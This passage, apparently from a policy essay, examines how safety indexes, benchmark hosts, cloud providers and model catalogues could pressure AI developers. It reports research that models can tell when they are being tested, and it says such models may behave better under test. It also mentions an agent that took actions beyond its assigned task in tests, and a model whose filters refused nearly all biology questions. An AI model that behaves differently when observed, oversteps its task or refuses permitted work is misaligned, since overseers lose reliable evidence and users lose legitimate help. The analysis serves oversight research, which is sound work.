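Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies instead of models. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns for restraint in AI development and organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. For the index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents, benchmark results and the companies' answers to a survey. The table compares these grades with those in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

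| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | not graded | F (0.33) |

Seven of the eight companies in both editions scored lower in July, and their average fell from 1.56 to 1.39. The indicators changed slightly between editions, and OpenAI dropped a grade over a difference of 0.03, so small changes in score mean little. The Future of Life Institute gave no company more than a D+ for existential safety, the category that covers preparation for the most extreme risks.

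The index doesn't seem to have stopped companies from weakening their commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have diluted or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approach a danger line. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the report as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. Meta did improve, partly by publishing a more detailed safety framework. But several other companies also improved as legal deadlines approached in the US and the EU, so the law may explain these improvements better than the wish for a higher grade.

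Graders also depend heavily on what companies publish. The institute lists ways for each company to raise its score with "relatively modest effort", including publishing a safety framework or a whistleblower policy. Both are worth having, but a company can publish them without making any model safer.

AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests the models themselves. It sends a chatbot thousands of hazardous requests in 12 categories, including violent crime, self-harm and weapons of mass destruction, and keeps some of the requests secret so that developers can't train on them. Software then counts the answers that break the benchmark's rules. A model earns "Good" if it breaks the rules 0.5 to 1.5 times as often as a reference system, and "Excellent" if fewer than 0.1% of its answers break them.

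A model rated "Excellent" could still give up to 1,000 bad answers to a million hazardous requests, and a single answer with working instructions for a pathogen could matter more than all the rest. A chatbot that refused every request would score perfectly, so buyers need to read the grade alongside a measure of usefulness.

### Models that recognise tests

Buyers learn little from a safety score if the model behaves better when it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which were which. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

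These results show only that models could recognise tests, not that they behaved differently in them. Newer models are much more capable, so hosts should assume that they recognise tests at least as well. Even if the developer intends no deception, training that rewards good behaviour mainly in situations that look like tests may teach a model to behave well mainly in those situations.

Tests can still expose bad behaviour, as OpenAI's did before it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, but a reassuring result is harder to trust. In Gujarat, engineers dealt with a similar problem by returning to the plants unannounced. A benchmark host has no direct equivalent because the model reads every question and may behave differently if one looks like a test. The host could make its tests look more like ordinary requests, or check how the model behaves with real users. Checking behaviour with real users requires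 the developer's cooperation, and outside evaluators with employee-level access are better placed to get it than a public leaderboard.

### What a host can subtract

A host can measure length, like loudness, in the product itself, and a developer can usually reduce it without making the product worse. Flattery is harder to measure, because someone has to decide when praise is unearned. But once a host has a reasonable measure, it can add flattery to the equation as another element of style. The host doesn't need to subtract the effect of guessing, because it can penalize wrong answers.

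A benchmark host can't correct skipped safety testing in this way. Suppose two developers train identical models, and only one spends an extra month looking for faults. If that developer finds and fixes a dangerous fault that shows up once in 100,000 conversations, a benchmark of 6,000 questions would have only about a 6% chance of catching it in the other model, so both models would probably get the same score. The host could ask each developer for evidence of its testing, but it would then be judging documents, as the Future of Life Institute mostly does.

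Raw capability is easy to measure, and most buyers use leaderboards to compare it. A host that removed capability from its scores would have little left to report, and buyers would go to another host. Publishing capability scores may make the race more dangerous, since teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model took greater risks when they knew how capable their rivals were. A host can put a safety score next to the capability score, as some cloud storefronts now do, but a buyer who wouldn't suffer the harm from an unsafe model has little reason to choose a less capable one for its safety score.

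## Cloud and compute providers

A compute provider can affect how much capability a developer builds, whereas a benchmark host can't remove raw capability from its scores without losing readers. Developers train their largest models on tens of thousands of specialised chips, which have to be close together because they exchange data constantly. Such data centres are expensive to build and cheaper to run in bulk, so some leading developers rent them.

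Few companies can supply that much computing power. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments use compute providers much as they use banks, which must check their customers' identities, keep records and block illicit payments. Compute providers would secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers do, and enforce rules by limiting access.

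### What a provider can observe

A provider has to know who is paying, which chips they have rented and for how long. It also monitors power and network traffic to keep the machines running. But it doesn't normally look at a customer's code or data, and its terms of service usually rule this out unless maintenance or the law requires it. The table summarises what Heim and colleagues learned from providers' privacy policies and from interviews with six providers.

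| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Usually | Yes, but the work becomes less efficient |
| How hard each chip is working | Sometimes | Yes, but the work becomes less efficient |
| Code, training data, design of the model | No | Hidden by default |

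Billing records are enough to estimate how much computing a customer has done:

operations = chips × operations per chip per second × seconds × utilisation

Suppose a customer rents 50,000 chips for 90 days, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and utilisation (the fraction of top speed that a chip reaches in practice) is 40%. The chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in total. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations, so this customer could have done a reportable run. It could also have done a hundred small runs instead, because the total is only an upper limit on the size of any single job.

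A job's pattern of activity helps providers identify large training runs, which keep their chips steadily busy, move data between machines in regular patterns and exchange little data with the internet. In one set of more than 3,000 jobs, software could tell different kinds of AI work apart with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubt that it would do as well in a commercial data centre, where jobs are more varied, and think that even a 5% error rate may be too high. If a provider checked 1,000 large jobs, of which 10 were reportable training runs, a 5% error rate would mean flagging nine or ten of those runs correctly and about 50 other jobs by mistake. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest that customers declare what they are running, and that providers investigate when the activity doesn't match the declaration.

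A developer could try to hide a training run by splitting it among several providers, as money launderers split a large deposit into small ones. This would be hard at the frontier, because a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing as the last. If the reporting limit were just above what today's models used, a developer would need around ten providers to keep each part below it. The limit would need regular revision, though, because better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given capability.

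None of this information shows whether a developer is being careful. A month of skipped safety testing would hardly show up in the power use of a company that trains and runs large models. Heim and colleagues see confidential computing as the best hope for checking such things. In confidential computing, a chip keeps code and data hidden even from the machine's owner but can certify selected facts about them. A developer might use it to prove that it had run a particular safety test and got a particular result, without revealing the model, though this wouldn't show that the test was any good. When Heim and colleagues wrote, nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use.

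### Guarding models and cutting off customers

Providers already guard their buildings, update their hardware and keep customers' systems apart. According to Heim and colleagues, when both provider and customer are careful, the customer is well protected against most opportunistic attackers but almost certainly not against state-backed hackers. If all large providers had to meet a higher security standard, a developer could no longer save money by choosing a less secure one. The developer could still be careless with its own passwords, staff and software, which the provider doesn't control.

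Keeping records is the easiest job because providers already do it. After an accident, those records could help investigators trace a harmful model to whoever trained it.

Enforcement is technically easy too, if it means closing a customer's account. Shutting down one dangerous model is harder, because the provider would need to know which of the customer's jobs were running the model, and it can't find out without seeing code or data. Closing the whole account of a company like OpenAI, which has around a billion users, would cause so much disruption that few developers would believe the threat. Heim and colleagues suggest milder measures, such as reducing a customer's capacity or withholding a large cluster until the customer shows that it has notified the government. Refusing extra chips for the next training run is a more believable threat, because nobody depends on a model that hasn't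 been trained yet.

### Conditions on training and on running models

A provider can set conditions on training a model, which apply before the model exists and only to the few customers who need an enormous cluster. It can also set conditions on running a model, which apply when the public can use it. For example, it could refuse to host a model for millions of users until the developer had passed an outside safety evaluation.

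Running a model for one person takes far less computing than training it. If a developer has published a model's weights, someone who wants to misuse it can buy a few chips or rent them anywhere. A condition on running models therefore restrains companies that serve many customers much more than it restrains criminals. The condition would also have to cover the versions that cloud providers themselves resell to businesses.

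A compute provider's limit on the size of single training runs would not affect most of OpenAI's research computing. The company divided its computing about evenly in 2025 between serving users and research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, most of its research computing went to experiments, not to the final training runs that produce its models. Forecasters expected little from Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay for much the same reason.

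A limit on each developer's total computing would also cover experiments, and a provider could measure that total from the developer's bill. But the common rule that greatly reduced the risk in Gan's model limited only the share spent on capability research. Power and network readings can help distinguish training from serving users, but they can't show whether an experiment makes a model more capable or safer. A provider would have to rely on the developer's word or on confidential computing for that.

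### Identity checks and the law

Lawmakers have concentrated on the simpler task of identifying customers. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require American providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. According to the law firm Baker Botts, providers would also have to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

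Customers can forge documents or hide behind a shell company. For the few who want frontier-scale computing, Heim and colleagues recommend the thorough checks that banks make on risky clients, including identifying who ultimately owns the business. They would extend the checks to American customers, since American developers can build dangerous models too.

The Commerce Department doesn't appear to have finished the rule. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, lists the department's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* as a proposal, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind part of it. In May 2025, the department announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader set of limits on chip exports. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* concluded that the rescission would leave no US export control on renting out cloud computing. Morrison Foerster's *AI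 Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* explains that, under new guidance, companies may still need a licence to supply chips or support to a data centre if they know that the data centre will train models for Chinese firms.

The Commerce Department doesn't count cloud computing as an export, and Congress has tried to close this gap. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring (2026). The bill would let the department require licences for foreign access to controlled chips over the internet. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. In June, two members of the House introduced a less strict bill, the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets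 China AI Loophole* (2026). The executive branch has been less consistent. In March, the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

Microsoft, one of the largest providers, wants the government to go further. On 8 December 2026, its president, Brad Smith, renewed a call for mandatory customer screening and reports of suspicious activity, according to *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (The News International, 2026). The screening would apply to clouds that sell frontier-scale computing, according to *AI Safety Laws Must Pass by 2027, Microsoft Urges* (Mills, 2026). Smith's plan would exempt open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, but he argued that screening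 would add some protection against their misuse. The plan would also let the government halt the release of a frontier model that it judged too dangerous.

Microsoft may see a mandate as protection against competitors. If one provider screens customers and another doesn't, the first bears the cost and may lose business to the second, whereas a legal duty would apply to both. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, instead compared the proposals to pulling up the ladder on smaller rivals. The exemption for smaller models partly addresses that complaint.

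Identity checks alone would do little about the race between American developers, because cloud providers already know who OpenAI and Anthropic are. The checks could help indirectly by slowing Chinese developers, whose progress American companies often give as a reason to hurry. They would also give regulators a list of customers to whom a later safety condition could apply.

### Who owns the chips

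A provider can impose conditions only on computing it controls. The table gives Epoch AI's median estimates of the computing that five leading developers used at the end of 2025, in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Information about the suppliers comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

| Developer | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | Where the computing comes from |
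|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | Parent company |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | Parent company |

OpenAI and Anthropic, which own almost none of the hardware they use, account for about 48% of the total. The estimates are rough, and Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. OpenAI and Anthropic may also become less dependent on the companies they rent from. Epoch AI cites reports that both want their own computing hardware and that Anthropic planned to buy many of Google's AI chips in 2026.

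Many cloud providers also invest in the AI developers that rent their computing power. Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Google also owns a stake in Anthropic. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Nvidia is not among the largest cloud providers, but it sells them most of their AI chips, so it earns more when developers train larger models.

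Cloud providers also earn money when customers use the models. Anthropic paid its cloud partners about $360 million in 2025 as their share of sales, equal to 8% of its revenue, according to a press report cited by Epoch AI. A provider that refused to run an Anthropic model could therefore lose rental income, its share of sales and some of the value of its investment. App stores had much less at stake when they removed a nudify app.

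However, cloud providers can also have conflicts of interest. Google rents chips to Anthropic while Google DeepMind competes with it, and Amazon and Microsoft also develop their own models. A provider might be too lenient with a developer it has invested in, or too strict with one that threatens its own products. Heim and colleagues worry most about leniency, because a provider and a developer that both profit from fast progress have a reason to agree on false reports. They suggest outside inspections, whistleblower protections and possibly limits on the closest partnerships.

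### If one large provider stays out

Average coverage of 48% may not be enough, even though admission rules needed only 20% to 40% in the earlier examples, because the coverage is uneven. If clouds applied a safety condition only to outside customers, coverage would be almost total for OpenAI and Anthropic and zero for the three developers that use a parent company's chips. Those three could then take customers from OpenAI and Anthropic, which would have to hold back. Heim and colleagues would therefore treat a company's own AI lab like any other customer. Google would then have to refuse chips to Google DeepMind under the same conditions as to Anthropic, and nobody outside Google could be sure it would without an inspection.

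Suppose every large provider but one applies the rule, including to its own lab. A developer that is refused chips can go to the remaining provider, so the rule's strength depends on how much of the lost computing the developer can replace in time. In a hypothetical case, the participating providers supply 75% of a developer's computing, and the outsider can replace two-thirds of that within a few months. The developer then loses only 25% of its computing. In the earlier game, that loss would deter it if cutting corners cost it 2, but not if cutting corners cost it 0.5 or saved it money.

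An outsider as large as Google could weaken the rule even more. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts Google's share at around a quarter of all the AI computing sold since 2022. Nvidia alone had sold the equivalent of more than 13 million H100s by the end of 2025, so a quarter of the world's total must exceed 3 million, nearly twice what OpenAI was using. Google couldn't supply all of that at once, because its own products and existing customers need it. But Epoch AI notes that much of the world's AI computing doesn't go to the leading labs, so a provider willing to displace other work could make room for a leading lab over time. Refusing to supply a developer puts the most pressure on it when chips are scarce and it can't wait.

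Developers could also avoid oversight by using providers abroad. Heim and colleagues expect that if the US acted alone, some developers would move their work to countries with looser rules. They propose that a group of countries sell advanced chips only to places with similar oversight. This would work only while the US and its allies dominated production of those chips, and it could reduce American chipmakers' sales and encourage other countries to build their own industries.

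Despite these gaps, compute providers can threaten more of a developer's potential gains than any intermediary that deals only in finished products. In the earlier example, a developer could gain 5 from extra sales and 95 from a lasting technical lead, of which a storefront could threaten only the 5. The developer needs computing power to win the lead, so a provider that withholds that power threatens the 95 as well.

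### When providers have refused service

There is no well-known case of a cloud company cutting off a leading AI developer for neglecting safety. Cloud companies have dropped other customers, usually under public pressure. In January 2021, days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler, saying the site had failed to remove violent posts. Parler sued, but a judge declined to order Amazon to restore service. The site returned with a different host about five weeks after Amazon dropped it.

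In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The Guardian had reported that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, and some Microsoft employees had protested. Microsoft said it had reviewed its own business records, not the customer's content. The case shows that a provider can act on information it already holds, but journalists were the ones who found out what the customer was doing.

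Neither customer was as valuable to its provider as OpenAI is to Microsoft or Anthropic is to Amazon. An AI developer would also find it harder to switch hosts than Parler did, because few hosts have a spare cluster of 50,000 chips.

The closest case in AI is a threat that SpaceX has not carried out. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to lease its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, then wrote that the company reserved the right to take back the computing power if Anthropic's AI engaged in "actions that harm humanity". Fortune (2026) reported that the condition was not in the press release, and it is unclear whether it is in the contract. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumed that Musk would personally decide what counted as harm and called this a new supply risk for Anthropic.

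Musk isn't a neutral judge, given the sexualised images that people had made with his chatbot, Grok. SpaceX may not need a safety reason to take back its chips. The lease runs for 180 days and either continues or ends on 90 days' notice. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* points out that the short term lets SpaceX recover the chips if it needs more for Grok. If it did recover them, outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was worried about safety or wanted to weaken a competitor.

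### Confidentiality, market power and governments

Developers have good reason not to want a cloud provider inspecting their work, especially one that builds competing models. Heim and colleagues reply that the most useful facts are the amount of computing and the general kind of job, which providers can learn without opening any files. Only customers spending tens of millions of dollars or more would be affected, so ordinary users would keep their privacy. This addresses the concern about trade secrets in the code, but the date and size of a training run are also valuable to a rival, and providers would have to pool such facts to catch a run split between them. An independent body could collect this information so that no provider saw another's customers.

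A second worry is that the scheme would give more power to companies that already have too much. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* argues that Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate cloud computing and can use that position to favour their own products. Its proposed remedies include requiring cloud providers to serve all customers on equal terms and separating them from businesses that compete with their customers. Equal terms are compatible with a safety condition if the condition is public and applies to everyone. Separation would remove much of the conflict of interest. But if it led to many more providers, it could make rules harder to enforce, which Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, warn is a risk of decentralising the AI industry.

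Governments could misuse the system too. Officials might use a provider's records to spy on foreign companies, or order it to cut off a developer that displeased them. Heim and colleagues mention a 2017 Chinese law requiring companies to help the intelligence services, and American orders in 2022 for access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts. Arbitrary treatment is already a concern. In July 2026, after abrupt export-control moves on Anthropic and OpenAI, Smith complained that Washington was regulating AI without transparent rules (Stan, 2026, *Brad Smith*).

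Confidential computing would limit what a provider could hand over to the government, and providers could report only suspected violations instead of sending all their records. Written rules and a right of appeal would make politically motivated refusals easier to challenge, but they would not fully protect a developer in a close race. If a provider stopped a developer's training run for two months during an appeal, the developer could win the appeal and still lose its lead.

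## Model catalogues and model hubs

The cloud companies that rent out chips also sell finished models. A business that wants to build software on Claude can buy access from Anthropic or through a catalogue such as Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry or Google's cloud. Models in a catalogue run on the cloud company's computers, so that company can filter their answers or stop the service at any time.

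A model hub such as Hugging Face can refuse or remove a model, but it has no control over copies people have already downloaded.

### Checks before a model goes on sale

Microsoft uses its own responsible AI standards to evaluate the models in its catalogue that it sells directly. It has not evaluated the rest, which include Anthropic's models and open models from Hugging Face, and its terms class them as "Non-Microsoft Products". A buyer can't assume that Microsoft has tested a model just because the catalogue offers it.

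Microsoft scans the more prominent models for malware, backdoors and tampering, according to VPNCentral's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware*. The scans help protect the customer's systems from a corrupted file, but they don't show whether the model would help someone plan an attack. Anthropic runs many of its own safety tests, so the lack of a Microsoft evaluation probably matters more for open models whose developers have tested them very little.

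### Microsoft's safety ranking

In 2025, Microsoft began to rank models by safety. Its catalogue already ranked them by quality, cost and throughput (how fast they produce text). Sarah Bird, Microsoft's head of responsible AI, said the new category would let customers "just directly shop and understand" what models can do, according to Verdict. The ranking went live on 20 June, as Liu (2025), in *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry*, announced. Microsoft describes three tests in its documentation:

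| Test | What it measures | Better result | Microsoft's own filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | How often a model gives a harmful answer to a harmful request | Fewer harmful answers | Off |
| ToxiGen | How well a model tells hateful sentences about minority groups from harmless ones | More accurate detection | Off |
| WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) | What a model knows about sensitive topics in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | Less knowledge | On |

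Microsoft's main safety ranking of models is based only on HarmBench. Verdict had reported that it would be based on ToxiGen and WMDP, but Microsoft gave each of those a separate leaderboard.

HarmBench covers seven kinds of harm, from harassment to chemical and biological weapons. Microsoft calls its HarmBench score an "attack success rate", which is misleading because Microsoft uses no attacks and just asks the model directly. According to Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench*, the original test disguises its requests with 16 attack methods for getting past a model's refusals. Microsoft's score measures how a model responds to people who openly ask for something harmful, but not how well it would resist someone trying to trick it.

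Direct requests also seem too easy for current models. Stanford AIMS, a database of AI tests, lists HarmBench as saturated, meaning that models do so well on it that it no longer separates them reliably. The AIMS version has 400 requests, so a model that gives harmful answers to 1% of them differs from one at 2% by only four answers, which could easily be chance.

The other two tests measure what a model recognises or knows, rather than whether it refuses to do harm. A model that recognises hate speech, as ToxiGen requires, might still write it on request. Knowledge worsens a model's WMDP result even if the model would never share it with an attacker. Microsoft's quality score includes tests of chemistry and other sciences, so a developer that teaches its model more science may raise its quality score and worsen its WMDP result.

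Microsoft tells customers about many of these limits, including that no single public benchmark can represent the full safety of a system and that the results may overestimate or underestimate how safe a model is in real use.

Buyers can see the safety scores on a leaderboard and on a chart that plots safety against quality. Liu suggests using the chart to find the safest model at a given level of quality, or the highest-quality model that meets a chosen safety threshold. A company that sets such a threshold in effect creates an admission rule for its own purchases. But the leaderboards cover only part of the catalogue, with priority for models that Microsoft sells directly, so some models that Microsoft hasn't evaluated may be missing from the ranking too.

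In June 2026, a year after the ranking's launch, Microsoft still listed safety among its leaderboards, though it labelled the feature a preview and did not recommend it for production use. There is no public evidence that the ranking has changed what customers buy, or that any developer has altered a model to rank higher. A large effect would be surprising, because buyers have little reason to give up quality to protect outsiders.

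### Filters that the seller adds

Microsoft can also make models safer without changing what customers choose. Its catalogue comes with filters, called Guardrails, that detect and block violent, sexual, hateful and self-harm content. Since the same filters can apply to models from different developers, they make those models behave more alike.

Suppose one model gives a hateful answer to 1% of the requests that invite one, another does so for 10%, and Microsoft's filter catches 95% of hateful answers from both. Customers would then see hateful answers to 0.05% and 0.5% of those requests. The filter would shrink the gap between the models from 9 percentage points to 0.45.

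This is a form of normalization. The second developer can no longer attract customers by being more permissive, because the filter blocks most of what its model allows. But a developer can also do less safety work if it expects the seller's filter to make up for it, whereas a record producer saves no money when Spotify lowers a song's volume. In terms of the earlier game, the filter reduces both the advantage of escalating, *a*, and the developer's own loss, *c*. It may therefore protect the seller's customers without making developers any more careful, and it doesn't protect people who use the same model elsewhere.

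Microsoft says the default filters don't target cybersecurity, biosecurity or chemical security. Leaving them on during the WMDP test therefore probably makes little difference to the result. A filter for hateful or violent text also wouldn't necessarily catch an AI agent that takes actions beyond its assigned task, as GPT-6.1 Astra did in OpenAI's tests.

Microsoft could add filters for these risks, but it would have to distinguish attackers from researchers who ask similar questions. This is hard to do. With Anthropic's own filters, Claude Fable 5 refused nearly all the biology questions in one host's tests. If only one catalogue added a strict filter, biologists could buy the same model from another catalogue without it.

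### Why hubs find models hard to moderate

*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes Hugging Face's first well-known moderation dispute, which took place in 2022. Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, further trained GPT-J, an open language model, on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful 4chan forum. He let the resulting chatbot, GPT-4chan, post on the forum more than 30,000 times, and uploaded the model to Hugging Face.

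Hugging Face had no content policy covering such a case. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, disliked the model but at first suggested keeping it online with more warnings and without the features that made it easy to try. The staff eventually blocked access to it completely. One user objected that "a model is a tool" that others could use for good or bad purposes, including research on detecting hate speech.

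Gorwa and Veale argue that models are difficult to moderate because they are tools that can also contain content. A language model can memorise parts of its training data and repeat them when prompted; GPT-J memorised at least 1% of its training data. A model can also piece together information that never appeared in one place, such as a person's biography assembled from several websites. If the training data included private or illegal material, a hub may be hosting that material without knowing it. The hub often can't see the training data, and even if it could, it might not be able to predict what the model would reconstruct.

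The law may still hold the hub responsible. British law on child abuse images, for example, covers data that someone could convert into such an image, and Gorwa and Veale think a model could meet this definition in some circumstances.

A hub that judges a model as a tool has to decide whether to consider the uses the developer intended, the ways people have misused the model, or the ways they are likely to misuse it. The developer's intentions are the easiest to check, because the developer usually describes them on the model's page, but a dishonest developer can write an innocent description. To learn about actual misuse, the hub has to track what happens to a model after people download it. To predict likely misuse, it needs experts who can assess what the model can do. Hugging Face already hosted more than 300,000 models in August 2023, far too many for experts to examine one by one.

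Hugging Face has written broader rules since the GPT-4chan dispute. A policy from June 2023 lets it consider where a model came from, how its developers handle it and how people have used it. The company can restrict access to a model as well as remove it.

It also offers gating, which lets an uploader require people to accept a licence and share their contact details before they download a model. OpenRAIL, one family of these licences, withdraws permission from anyone who uses a model to try to predict criminality. The licence for Falcon 180B, a large model from Abu Dhabi, forbids using it to harm "living beings in any way". Gating can discourage casual misuse and gives the uploader a list of who downloaded the model. But a determined person can give false details, and neither the hub nor the uploader can take back a downloaded copy.

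When Gorwa and Veale wrote, European law put little pressure on hubs to do more. The strictest duties in the EU's Digital Services Act apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. GitHub, a software hosting site much larger than the model hubs, reported only 11 to 12 million. The draft AI Act didn't clearly cover hubs either, because they neither develop nor use the models they host.

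### Civitai and the payment companies

Suppliers posed a greater threat to Civitai, a hub for image-generating models, than regulators did. Civitai lets people download models and generate images on its site. At one stage, OctoML generated these images on Amazon's servers. 404 Media reported that OctoML executives had said some of the images "could be categorized as child pornography". Both companies tightened their rules after the investigation.

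Payment companies later forced much larger changes at Civitai, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. The site banned content depicting incest, self-harm and several fetishes. It also made content showing real people harder to find and stopped that content from earning money.

Civitai lost its card processor despite these changes. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that the site would stop taking card payments on 23 May 2025, and that users would then be unable to buy Buzz, its currency for generating images, or start new memberships. The same month, Civitai banned all models designed to imitate real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site attributed the ban partly to new AI rules in the US and Europe, so pressure from payment companies may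 not have been the only cause.

The banned models soon reappeared elsewhere. Civitai gave uploaders a short time before it removed the models, and users organised on the chat service Discord to save copies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that they had moved more than 5,000 to Hugging Face. Many users and model makers went to Tensor.Art, a rival of Civitai. In July 2025, Tensor.Art also restricted pornographic and celebrity models under pressure from payment companies, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

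Payment companies were effective against Civitai because it needed money from the people who used its models. They could also apply the same pressure to a rival that took in Civitai's users, which Civitai could not do itself. They probably had less influence over Hugging Face, which hosts models for free and earns money from other services, such as running models for businesses. The 5,000 image models would have contributed little to Hugging Face's income.

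Civitai's ban may still have reduced harm. 404 Media expected it to significantly hamper the production of nonconsensual pornography, at least for a while, and models are harder to find and use in an archive than on a site with an image generator. But a hub doesn't have to depend on payments, or even on a company. Gorwa and Veale's survey of 11 model-sharing services included Shoggoth Systems, a peer-to-peer network with no content policy and no known home country. A payment company would have trouble pressuring such a service.

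### How much AI use passes through these routes

The best figures on catalogues come from Anthropic's stock market listing documents. Cloud catalogues provided 11% of the company's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, which draws on Reuters' reporting. The share was 48% in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

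Anthropic sold the rest directly. Subscriptions brought in $789 million in 2025, according to 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌，招股书揭示估值2万亿美元的Anthropic“云计算大厂依赖症* (2026). That was about 17% of its revenue. If it sold nearly all of those subscriptions itself, the remaining 36% came mostly from customers who connected their own software to its models without going through a cloud catalogue.

A difference in accounting shows the minimum share of OpenAI's sales that go through cloud companies. When a customer spends $100 on Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, puts OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent sales projected over a year) at $50 billion by its own method and about $70 billion by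 Anthropic's. The cloud companies keep the $20 billion difference, so customers must be spending at least that much through them, or 29% of the $70 billion.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined sales that partners handle. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, equivalent to about $46 billion a year. If 48% of that came through catalogues, the partners' share is at least 36%. If OpenAI's partners keep only half of what customers pay them, the share is about 54%.

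Catalogues account for a smaller share of use than of revenue, because many of the roughly one billion people who use ChatGPT get it free, directly from OpenAI. Catalogues also have no independent influence over Google, which sells its models through its own cloud.

If customers could buy Claude only through catalogues, 36% would be enough for an admission rule to work in some of the earlier examples, where the threshold was between 20% and 40%. But a business that can't get Claude from a catalogue can buy it from Anthropic. If half of the affected customers did so, the catalogues could withhold only 18% of sales, even if they all acted together.

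A single catalogue has even less power. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude. OpenAI was once tied more closely to Microsoft, but the two companies revised their agreement in April 2026 to let OpenAI offer its models on other clouds, according to *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (陆, 2026). This gave customers more choice but also made any safety condition Microsoft might set easier to avoid.

Catalogues may have more influence when choosing which models to promote. In its filing, Anthropic told investors that the cloud companies' sales networks help it reach customers on a scale that any single organisation would struggle to match. It also warned that these companies can see its prices and commercial terms, which could affect how hard they promote its models. A cloud company could use the same influence for safety by having its sales staff recommend the more careful developers first. That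 would reduce a careless developer's sales without cutting off its existing customers.

Hubs have almost no direct influence over the leading developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the weights of their most capable models, so hubs can't host them. A hub's rules can affect developers of open models, who want people to find and download their work, but those developers can also publish on another hub or on their own websites.

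## What would make intermediaries act

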